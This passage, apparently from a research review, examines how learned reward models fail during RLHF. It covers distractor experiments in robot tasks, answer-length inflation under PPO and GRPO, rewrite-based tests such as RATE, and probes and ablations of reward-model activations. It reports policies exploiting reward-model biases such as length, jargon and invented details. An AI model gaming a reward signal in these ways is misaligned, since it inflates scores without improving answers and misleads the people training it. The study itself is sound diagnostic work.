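Later studies made the causal case clearer by deliberately adding a distractor. In a simulation from *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, and during training the larger cube is always red. A standard reward model judged 98% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colors. When the model worked from images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually preferred the wrong cube. Both colors and both sizes had appeared in training, and only the combination was new. This is a causal failure without extrapolation under the working test, which considers the training range one feature at a time.

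Even a perfect correlation did not always mislead the reward model. In a pushing task with the same design, but with positions instead of images as input, accuracy after the swap was still 98.7%. Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, which made little difference to standard reward models. This is unsurprising when size and color are perfectly correlated in the data.

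*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) used a looser correlation. An agent crosses a grid carrying a glass of water, which ripples until the agent stops. Calm water usually means that the agent has reached the goal, but the water also calms if the agent stops anywhere else. In one set of 25 runs, standard training failed six times, so whether the mistake occurred depended partly on chance in training. More data did help here, though some runs still failed with 900 comparisons. Standard training needed 1,500 to match the consistency of Chen and colleagues' method for choosing informative comparisons.

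Some failures involve no distractor. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze learned rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch. In one environment with two rooms, the agent should stay in the inner room, and the policies that supplied the comparisons rarely left it. The reward model sometimes gave parts of the outer room very high scores, and new policies then went there. Averaging five reward models eliminated these failures. This fits the limited-data account better than either of the two main readings, since the reward model had learned too little about the outer room.

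McKinney and colleagues also produced failures in HalfCheetah, where Tien and colleagues had comparatively good results, by training the data-gathering policy for longer between rounds of comparisons. As the policy's attempts improved, the comparisons became concentrated on good running, and new policies trained on the resulting reward did worse. The same task can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on which attempts people compare.

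### From robots to language models

The robot experiments show that both kinds of mistake occur, and that a reward model can make either while predicting preferences almost perfectly. They don't show how common each is in language reward models. Researchers chose the tasks and inputs, and in the planted designs they also chose how closely a distractor correlated with the true cause, so the number of failures of each kind partly depends on those choices. The robot policies also typically start from random behavior and can reach any state the simulator allows, whereas a language model already produces fluent text when training starts and often trains under a KL penalty.

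Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, applied the planted design to text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a fixed noise term determined the better choice, while seven other fields, such as the building's age, only correlated with quality in training. In another task, the safer of two responses was always labeled the better one, and the researchers inserted emojis so that the safer response usually had more. They reversed both correlations at test time.

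Moya and colleagues also added ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the useless features, to teach the model to ignore those features. With 500 randomly chosen ties, accuracy on the reversed tests was 74.6% for hotels and 59.3% for emojis. Choosing the ties on which the model's scores differed most raised accuracy to 92.1% and 68.4%. The emoji figure is still low for a feature that has nothing to do with safety. They cite a theoretical result that a model can keep relying on useless features even with unlimited comparisons, if the comparisons all come from the same distribution.

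The researchers inserted the emoji feature themselves, so they knew in advance that it was worthless. Nobody has a formula for how length or a confident tone affects the quality of an ordinary answer, so researchers have to measure how those features affect true reward.

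## Answer length as a test case

Length is a natural first feature to examine, because it is easy to count and optimized policies so often write long answers. It could relate to quality in any of three ways:

- **No effect.** Extra length does nothing for an answer by itself, as in the causal reading.
- **A benefit that fades.** Extra length helps only up to a point, as in the extremal reading.
- **An effect that depends on the prompt.** A reward model that treats every prompt alike is then right about some and wrong about others.

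### How much of the reward gain came from length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies how PPO changes answers when it raises the proxy reward. It uses 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings: WebGPT questions with human labels, technical questions from Stack Exchange with labels based on upvotes, and RLCD dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

They sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared each group's proxy rewards before and after training. A gain within a group can't come from a shift toward longer answers.

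| Setting | Average length before PPO | After PPO | Share of reward gain within length groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored almost no higher after training, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers. The comparison is rough for WebGPT and Stack, where the lengths before and after training barely overlapped. In runs with a stronger KL penalty, which kept WebGPT answers closer to their original length, the shares of the gain not due to length were 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. Stack's share may be the highest because its answers were already near the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

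These percentages measure the proxy reward, so they don't show whether the longer answers were better. They also include, as gains from length, any extra score for other features of the longer answers, such as any additional information they contained. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) attributes this problem to content and length varying together in natural answers.

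In the WebGPT labels, the longer answer won only 55.7% of comparisons, yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. This suggests that the model had learned little besides length, but it doesn't prove that the model overvalued length, since a model that had learned only a small, correct bonus for length would show a correlation of 1. The reward model predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices, and its confident errors on training comparisons were overwhelmingly cases in which the shorter answer had won. A network would behave this way if it couldn't detect informativeness and used length as a substitute.

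### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and ran PPO with a reward based only on length. For a target length L, the reward was

1 − |length/L − 1|

An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1, while one that is 50% shorter or longer earns 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. To measure quality, the researchers used AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which compared each policy's answers with those of the initial policy. The table gives average length in tokens, followed by the win rate:

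| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of 8 initial answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward in all three settings, although it does not depend on an answer's content. A policy can therefore obtain much of the apparent benefit of RLHF by optimizing length alone. But judged quality rose, which is evidence against the view that length is worthless. Either lengthening the answers helped up to a point, as the extremal reading says, or the simulated annotators shared the reward models' bias toward length, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

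Something besides length must have affected the judgments in the table, however. On RLCD, the length-only policy won 64% of comparisons with 98-token answers, but only 51% without the KL penalty, when it wrote 163-token answers. Those results alone could fit a benefit from length that ends at around 100 tokens, but the WebGPT results don't fit any single peak in length, because the win rate was 56% at 118 tokens, 48% at 141 and 58% at 230.

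Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains why the length-only reward improved answers. Repetitive text is unlikely under the initial policy, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy may have had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. If so, the answers improved because their content changed, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of length.

The researchers also chose targets that kept answers from becoming too long, which supplied the stopping point that a reward model lacks under the extremal reading. The experiment covers only the rising part of the curve, so it can't show what happens when a policy makes answers much longer. The WebGPT results suggest that the benefit may fade, since the learned reward produced answers nearly twice as long as the length-only reward did but gained only two more percentage points.

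### A nonlinear relation between length and reward

In Gao and colleagues' hypothetical example of extremal failure, the reward model learns that longer answers are always better. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, examined how real reward models' scores vary with length. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, then trained a small network to predict the score from the answer's length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases declined slightly.

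This curve levels off at around 100 tokens, so the reward model did not keep extrapolating a straight line. If quality levels off there too, the model learned the bend correctly from its data. But Zhao and colleagues did not measure quality at each length, so we can't tell from the curve whether the early rise is justified. The curve also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because answers above 100 tokens may differ from shorter ones in content. The researchers note that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, so the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

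On test comparisons where people preferred the longer answer, the reward model based on Gemma2-9B was right 80.9% of the time. It was right only 47.6% of the time when they preferred the shorter one, which is worse than guessing. This gap strongly suggests a mistake within the training range but doesn't prove one, because any predictor that uses a valid but imperfect clue makes most of its errors where the clue is misleading.

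### Twice the length and a higher score

More recent training runs show the same growth on a larger scale. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 chat models against an 8B reward model. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They compared standard GRPO with a version that multiplies each answer's reward by

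1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

They measured quality with two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores have no correction for length. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates, which use a statistical model to remove the part of the judge's preference that it attributes to length. Average length in tokens is in brackets:

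| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B | Modified | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B | Modified | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

For the 8B model, standard training doubled the length of Arena-Hard-Auto answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and raised the score by 13.4 points. The modified method raised the score by 15.6 points with almost no change in length, even though nothing corrected for length and the judge could have rewarded longer answers. The gain therefore didn't require the extra tokens.

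The penalty was also tiny. In the chat experiments α was 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length lost only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. This can still matter because GRPO divides reward differences by their spread within the group. When the answers to a prompt score almost equally well, length can determine which ones training reinforces. The same rescaling could turn a slight bias toward length in the reward model into steady growth in answer length. This suggests that by late in training, the extra tokens were adding very little proxy reward, at least on the 0-to-1 scale Li and colleagues used for the converted scores.

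These results still fit both main readings. The answers already averaged 1,171 tokens before training, so any benefit from length could have ended well before that point. The results show that another thousand tokens were unnecessary, but not whether the first few hundred helped.

The choice of judge matters a lot for the 4B model. After standard training, its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose 19.2 points, while its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell 6.2. The same policy looks much improved on the first benchmark and overoptimized on the second. The prompts differ too, so the correction for length may not explain the whole disagreement. The correction also affects which reading looks right, because if length really makes some answers better, the corrected win rate leaves out part of a real improvement.

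### Padding and detail

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined which features of long answers lead a language-model judge to prefer them. They had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval in different styles, then compare those answers with its ordinary ones. Pasting an ordinary answer three times in a row brought its win rate below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones. But answers to a prompt that asked for comprehensive detail beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

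The pasted answers come close to the working test because they triple the length without adding information. Length alone fails the test with this judge. This supports the causal reading, but only weakly, because tripling is a large change and the judge may penalize repetition in particular. The result also weakens the idea that simulated judges simply reward length, although Hu and colleagues report one case where GPT-4 chose a long answer and people chose a short one.

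The judge preferred the detailed answers, which added relevant information as well as words. A reward model therefore has a valid basis for scoring relevant detail highly, but not for scoring length itself highly, although a model that did either would give similar scores to most natural answers.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a length penalty reduced answers from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark with checkable answers, from 56% to 41%. The policy also expressed more confidence, and Lamparth and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to optimization shifting from length to confidence. The run therefore doesn't isolate the effect of shorter answers on accuracy, so it doesn't establish that length matters within the ordinary range.

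### When the effect depends on the prompt

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the answer length people want depends on the question. Their examples are a request for a simple explanation, where detail helps, and a question about what makes garlic spicy, where a direct answer is enough. In a sample of Reddit posts, the correlation between human ratings and answer length differed between forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice.

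Bu and colleagues' reward-model results are harder to interpret. A standard reward model was wrong on 19% of "length-sensitive" comparisons and 64% of "length-neutral" ones. But they assigned these labels according to whether the preferred answer was longer, so a model that favored length would show this gap even if every prompt called for the same length. A reward model that learned a separate weight on length for each prompt predicted 63.2% of choices, compared with 62.2% for the standard model. This small gain is consistent with an effect of length that depends on the prompt, but it doesn't show that length itself made any of those answers better.

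Answers to math problems can be checked automatically, which avoids a judge's bias. Li and colleagues also trained models on such problems, comparing standard training with a method that limits responses to about 4,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the limit cut average length from 12,885 tokens to 3,419 and lowered the score from 41.0 to 32.5. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, it cut length from 5,788 tokens to 1,438 but lowered the score only from 87.2 to 86.5. Room to reason seems to matter much more on hard problems. These results concern the length of a model's working rather than its explanations to users, and the limit also changed what the model learned during training.

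Summaries are an example at the other extreme. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained policies to summarize Reddit posts with and without a KL penalty. With the penalty, summaries averaged 51 tokens and had a GPT-4 win rate of 58%. Without it, they averaged 220 tokens and the win rate fell to 42%. Removing the penalty may have made the summaries worse in other ways too, but 220 tokens is long for a short summary, while it would be ordinary for a technical answer. Reward models also differ in what they learn about length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports some that penalize long answers in mathematics.

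When the effect of length depends on the prompt, a partly causal mistake can look purely extremal. Suppose half of all prompts ask for explanations and half for single facts. Each extra 100 words improves an explanation by 1 point, up to 300 extra words, and worsens a factual answer by 0.4 points. A reward model with a single weight on length might learn the average effect, a gain of 0.3 points per 100 words. If the policy lengthens every answer equally, average true reward rises by 0.9 points at 300 extra words. It then falls, returning to its starting level at 750 extra words.

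Length passes the working test when results are averaged over all prompts, so the failure appears extremal. On factual prompts alone, however, it fails from the first added word. Repairing the reward model so that it stops rewarding length after 300 extra words would allow an average gain of 0.9. If it also gave no reward for added length on factual prompts, the average gain would be 1.5.

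## Rewriting responses to test single features

If someone changes one feature of a response and nothing else, any change in the reward model's score must come from that feature. Comparing natural answers of different lengths can't isolate the effect of length, because those answers also differ in content. Single-feature edits are the intervention that the working test requires, but the studies that use them mostly measure their effect on proxy reward rather than true reward.

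### Correlations and edits

The simplest way to test a feature is to check whether existing responses that have it score higher than those that don't. Shen and colleagues plotted score against length for 4,000 outputs and found a strong correlation. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) call such comparisons naive because they also include the effects of whatever tends to accompany the feature. If the negative movie reviews in a data set contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes only typos will appear to reward positive sentiment.

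They propose measuring the average treatment effect, a standard quantity in causal inference:

average of [R(response with the feature) − R(response without the feature)]

Here R is the reward model's score, and the two responses are identical except for the feature being tested. Ordinary data contain almost no such pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on rewritten pairs. It describes generating perfect pairs as intractable and uses a language model to approximate them. Reber and colleagues also use a language model to approximate such pairs, for example by telling it to make an answer longer but change nothing else.

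The average effect of a feature on reward can cover all responses, only those that originally had the feature, or only those that lacked it. These three averages can differ substantially, because adding the feature where it is missing may change the reward more than removing it where it is present.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

Language models change more than the instructions ask for. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used as the rewriter, corrected typos even when told to change only something else. To see how much this matters, they inserted typos into movie reviews, but only into reviews that started with a vowel. A reward model should be indifferent to a review's first letter. The scores for one review, with typos in 30% of its words, were:

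| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The first rewrite no longer started with a vowel, but it also corrected typos, and it scored 2 points higher than the original. The typo corrections probably caused the increase, because restoring the vowel in the second rewrite left the score unchanged.

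More generally, let e be the feature's effect on the score and s the effect of everything else the rewriter changes. Adding the feature changes the score by e + s. Removing it changes the score by −e + s, which gives an estimate of e − s. If s were the same for every response and half the responses had the feature, the errors would cancel on average. But s depends on what the rewriter finds to correct. In the example, only reviews that started with a vowel contained the added typos, so the errors don't cancel.

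### Rewriting twice

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, works as follows:

1. Label each response as having the feature or lacking it.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the feature and leave everything else alone.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result so that the feature returns to its original state.
4. Score both rewrites and ignore the original.
5. Subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it, and average over all responses.

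The rewriter produced both versions, so both have corrected typos and tidier formatting. If the feature itself changes the score by e, and the side effects of adding and removing it change the score by s₁ and s₂, the difference in scores is e + s₁ − s₂. The side effects cancel on average if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unrequested changes in both directions.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The unrequested changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to that of the feature. For example, correcting a typo must change the score by the same amount in a long response as in a short one.

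In the vowel test, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words increased, while RATE's double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The researchers also used a sentiment classifier instead of a reward model, since length should have little effect on the classifier's output. RATE's estimate was again near zero, even when every positive review in the sample was long and every negative one was short.

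The assumption about direction is harder to defend for some features. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that rewriting human replies to be more receptive also made almost all of them more validating or more positive. A second rewrite that removed the receptiveness would probably remove much of the validation too, so RATE's estimate for receptiveness would include the effect of validation. Length has a similar problem, because a rewriter may add detail when lengthening an answer and delete detail when shortening one.

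Reber and colleagues print the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations written by internet users. The scores range from about 0.08 to 0.17, and give these estimates of the effect of length:

| Method | What it compares | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Long originals with short originals | 0.014 |
| One rewrite | Each original with its rewrite | 0.019 |
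| RATE | Each rewrite with its second rewrite | 0.002 |

The longer version scored higher in all eight cases with one rewrite, and in five with two. Eight answers are too few to be conclusive, but the full experiments gave similar results. Across several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias reported in reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to correct several biases in an earlier one, including length bias. It had improved on the earlier model less than the naive estimates suggested, and may have started to penalize complexity.

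If so, the longer answers that Singhal and colleagues observed are weaker evidence of a length bias than they seem, because training may lengthen answers by rewarding something else they contain. However, Reber and colleagues did not test the same reward models.

### Searching for the features that matter

With RATE, researchers have to choose the features in advance. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose them. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses and describes behaviors that might explain why a reward model scored one response higher, such as using bullet points or restating the question. Two edits then test each description:

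- **Add** the behavior to the lower-scored response. Its score should rise.
- **Remove** the behavior from the higher-scored response. Its score should fall.

The explainer first learns to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. In a second stage, it learns to prefer descriptions that passed both tests over descriptions that didn't. The researchers evaluated it on 300 new pairs, with three descriptions for each. The table shows success rates for a 4B explainer before and after the second stage:

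| Reward model | Add | Remove | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 45.0% → 65.3% | 42.5% → 58.6% | 32.3% → 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 39.8% → 59.4% | 35.0% → 51.7% | 27.1% → 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 48.5% → 55.8% | 46.5% → 53.3% | 38.0% → 42.9% |

Any change in the expected direction, however small, counts as a success. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about half of the single edits and a quarter of the pairs would succeed. The trained explainer does better than chance, but more than half of its descriptions fail at least one test.

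Yet the descriptions fit the responses well. For FsfairX-LLaMA3, a language-model judge given only a description and the two responses could pick the higher-scored response 91.6% of the time. A description can therefore identify a real difference between two responses that is not the reason for their scores.

The failures could have other causes too. A behavior may raise the score only in combination with others, so adding it alone to a poor answer may not help. The edits may also be faulty. On a sample of 50 pairs, two language-model judges gave the edits average ratings above 9 out of 10 for changing the behavior and little else, which makes faulty editing a less likely explanation for most failures. But a reward model's score may depend on small differences that the judges miss.

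He and colleagues don't rewrite twice, but they require success both when adding a feature and when removing it. This provides some protection, because a side effect that raises every score would help an addition pass but make a removal fail.

### The effect of the same edit on true reward

In one example, the prompt asks for v in the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. The higher-scored response works through several steps and arrives at 24, while the lower-scored one just states that v = 4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short response raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. This reward model evidently rewards worked steps. Such steps often help readers, though not when they lead to a wrong answer, and the score changes don't show whether the reward model should score them higher in general.

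RATE has the same limit, as Reber and colleagues acknowledge: it measures a reward model's sensitivity to a feature without reference to the purpose that the model serves. To diagnose a proxy failure, we also need to know what the same edit does to true reward. There are four combinations:

| Adding the feature raises proxy reward | Adding the feature raises true reward | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature is a valid basis for the score. If larger amounts do harm, the failure is extremal. |
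| Yes | No | The failure is causal. |
| No | Yes | The reward model misses something useful, and optimization may sacrifice it. |
| No | No | The feature is irrelevant, and any correlation with the score comes from something else. |

The table applies to edits within the training range and doesn't account for the size of the effects. A feature can raise both rewards while the reward model gives it far too much weight, which is a partly causal failure. The Bradley–Terry formula puts both effects on a common scale. If an edit raises the proxy reward by 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the edited version 73% of the time. If they choose it only 55% of the time, the edit raised the true reward by about 0.2, so the reward model overvalued it by a factor of five.

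*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to filling in the table. It uses RATE's double rewriting to create pairs of responses that differ mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

The reward models preferred answers with lists about as often as people did and disagreed with the majority of the human judges on only about 15% of pairs, so lists seem to belong in the first row of the table. Jargon and vagueness look like candidates for the second row, because the reward models preferred the edited version much more often than people did and disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs. The result for sycophancy is less clear. The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did overall, but disagreed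 with them on 40.6% of individual pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The correlation between jargon and human preference was lower in the edited pairs than in the training data, as the causal reading predicts if jargon accompanied good answers without improving them. For lists, the correlation was substantially higher in the edited pairs than in the training data.

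However, the edits exaggerate the features. In one example, the edit turns a plain remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis." Few ordinary answers contain that much jargon, and people could dislike it under either reading. With 100 pairs, a human win rate also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a small benefit. The jargon result favors the causal reading but doesn't establish it.

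Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search directly for features that belong in the second row. They define a bias as a feature that raises the reward model's score but that a language-model judge disfavors in more than half of comparisons. They rewrite each original response into one version with the feature and one without it, so both versions are rewrites, as in RATE. They applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a major reward-model benchmark.

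When users asked about made-up events, adding invented details raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 16% of cases. Specific details usually accompany knowledge of a subject, so this looks like a causal failure. On questions about politics, the reward model also gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words. This result is harder to classify because the training data probably contained very little text like it. Limited data may explain it better than either extremal or causal failure.

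Wang and colleagues also found that an edit's effect can depend on the prompt. Adding lists clearly raised the score for how-to questions but not across a broad mix of prompts. A feature can therefore belong in different rows for different tasks.

A feature's row also depends on who judges true reward. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers in its medical comparisons were systematically longer, even when they were no safer. So an edit that wins more human comparisons may not improve what the designers care about.

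Finding a feature in the second row also doesn't show that optimization will exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs against judges with deliberately added biases. In some runs, the proxy reward kept rising while the unbiased score fell or leveled off. But in two of the eight settings, the policy did not exploit the bias, possibly because it rarely produced the rewarded behavior in the first place.

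### Raising a feature by steps

Edits to ordinary responses can show whether a feature is useful in its usual range, but not where it stops being useful. In World B, the earlier example where length improves quality up to a point, adding one unit of length improves an average answer but slightly worsens one that already has a length of 3. RATE treats each feature as present or absent, so it estimates an average effect and can't find the length at which quality peaks.

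A dose-response experiment, like those that test a drug at several doses, could cover both ranges. For length, it might run as follows:

1. Choose a set of ordinary answers, and find out how long the answers in the reward model's training data were.
2. Rewrite each answer at several levels, for example with 0, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 extra words, so that some versions fall within the training range and others beyond it. The version with no extra words is also a rewrite, so it shares the rewriter's habits.
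3. Score every version with the reward model.
4. Have people compare each longer version with the version that has no extra words, or check the answers automatically where that is possible.
5. Plot the changes in proxy reward and true reward against the number of added words, separately for each type of prompt.

When an experimenter lengthens a response in steps, the steps within the training range test whether added length raises true reward, and the later steps show where any benefit ends. If length is partly a useful feature and partly a stand-in for something else, true reward should rise more slowly than the reward model's score from the start and then decline. The experimenter would need one series of rewrites that adds restatement and another that adds relevant detail, since the two may have different effects.

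Measuring true reward would be the expensive part, because detecting a human win rate of 55% with 80% reliability takes roughly 780 comparisons at each level. Comparisons do seem better than scoring answers against a detailed rubric. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers evaluated legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order better than rubrics did, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15, and took less than half as much time.

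No study appears to have carried out the full design, though several include parts of it. *RMGAP* (2026) uses responses written at five levels of formality, conciseness and three other aspects of style, but several aspects change at once. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, found that both people and language-model judges slightly preferred longer answers. The preference grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then weakened. This resembles an extremal curve, but the study compared different answers rather than edited versions of the same one, and the researchers suspected that some of the longest answers contained gibberish.

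*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) varies the length of a nonsensical text in steps, but records only the reward model's score. The score stayed modest at most lengths, then jumped at the last step.

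## Probes and ablations inside the reward model

Besides rewriting responses, researchers can examine or change a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes from each response. A probe tests whether the activations encode a feature such as length. An ablation removes that feature from the activations so that researchers can measure how the score changes.

A successful probe shows that the network represents a feature, but the score may not depend on it. A successful ablation shows that the score does depend on the feature. Neither shows that true reward depends on it, so neither can distinguish causal from extremal failure.

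### Removing a direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied both methods to five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and differ in the language model underneath: an 8B Llama, an 8B Qwen and a 0.6B Qwen. The fourth is an 8B Llama-based model from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older one based on a smaller network called DeBERTa. The procedure is short:

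1. Collect example responses with the feature and without it, and record their activations just before the layer that outputs the score.
2. Average each group, subtract one average from the other, and rescale the difference to length 1. The result is a direction p, known as a difference-of-means probe.
3. For a new response with activations h, compute p·h, which measures how much of the feature the response has.
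4. Subtract that amount and let the reward model score what remains.

The last step uses the formula

h_new = h − α(p·h)p

where α = 1 removes the direction completely and α = 0.5 removes half of it.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose wordy answers average (2.1, 2.6) and concise ones average (1.5, 1.8). The difference is p = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. For an answer with activations h = (2, 1), p·h is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removing the direction leaves (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), so the probe's output is now zero.

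In most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of these activations. With weights of 1 and 0.5, removing the probe's direction lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the score stays at 1. The probe detects wordiness equally well in both cases, but only the first reward model uses that direction to compute the score. In general, if w is the list of weights, removing the direction changes the score by −α(p·h)(w·p), which is zero when the weights are perpendicular to the probe.

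### Length, uncertainty and position

To test length, Fein and colleagues generated three answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems: a concise correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a wordy correct one. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. A reward model that cares only about correctness should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often in either version. The table shows how often each did so, before and after the researchers removed the length direction:

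| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long answers. Removing the direction brought that figure back to chance. An ablation can stop a reward model from using a feature, but it doesn't train the model to detect quality.

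The four newer models make the opposite mistake and penalize correct answers for being wordy. Their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Removing the direction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four. In the Llama-based Skywork model, the improvement was not statistically significant.

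On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety, the AllenAI model's scores still correlated positively with length (0.37), and removing the length direction raised the correlation to 0.44. The same reward model can therefore score longer answers higher across a mixed benchmark while penalizing extra words in a controlled comparison, which is another reason to distrust simple correlations with length.

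If true reward is correctness, extra words neither help nor hurt, and both the old bonus and the new penalty are causal mistakes. But that judgment depends on the test's design, in which both correct versions give the same answer, and a student might value the longer explanation. The prompt for the wordy answers also asked for more explanation and context, so the probe probably captures detail as well as length.

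For uncertainty, the team compared "The answer is ..." with the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think ...". Hedging a correct answer reduced the rate at which it beat an incorrect one by 22.6 points on average. Removing the direction brought this penalty to within 4 points of zero in all five models. It also revealed some useful sensitivity to whether the model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the Llama-based Skywork model had preferred the direct wording of a correct answer about 99% of the time in either case. After the removal, it preferred the direct wording 65% of the time when it could identify the answer as correct and 34% when it couldn't.

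In a related test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and checked which label the reward model scored highest. Ideally, high confidence would score highest on the questions the model could answer. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the top-scoring confidence level and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 in the 8B Qwen model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based Skywork model. Removing half left Skywork's correlation at 0.35. The directions evidently carried useful information as well as bias, so removing a biased feature can also remove part of a valid judgment.

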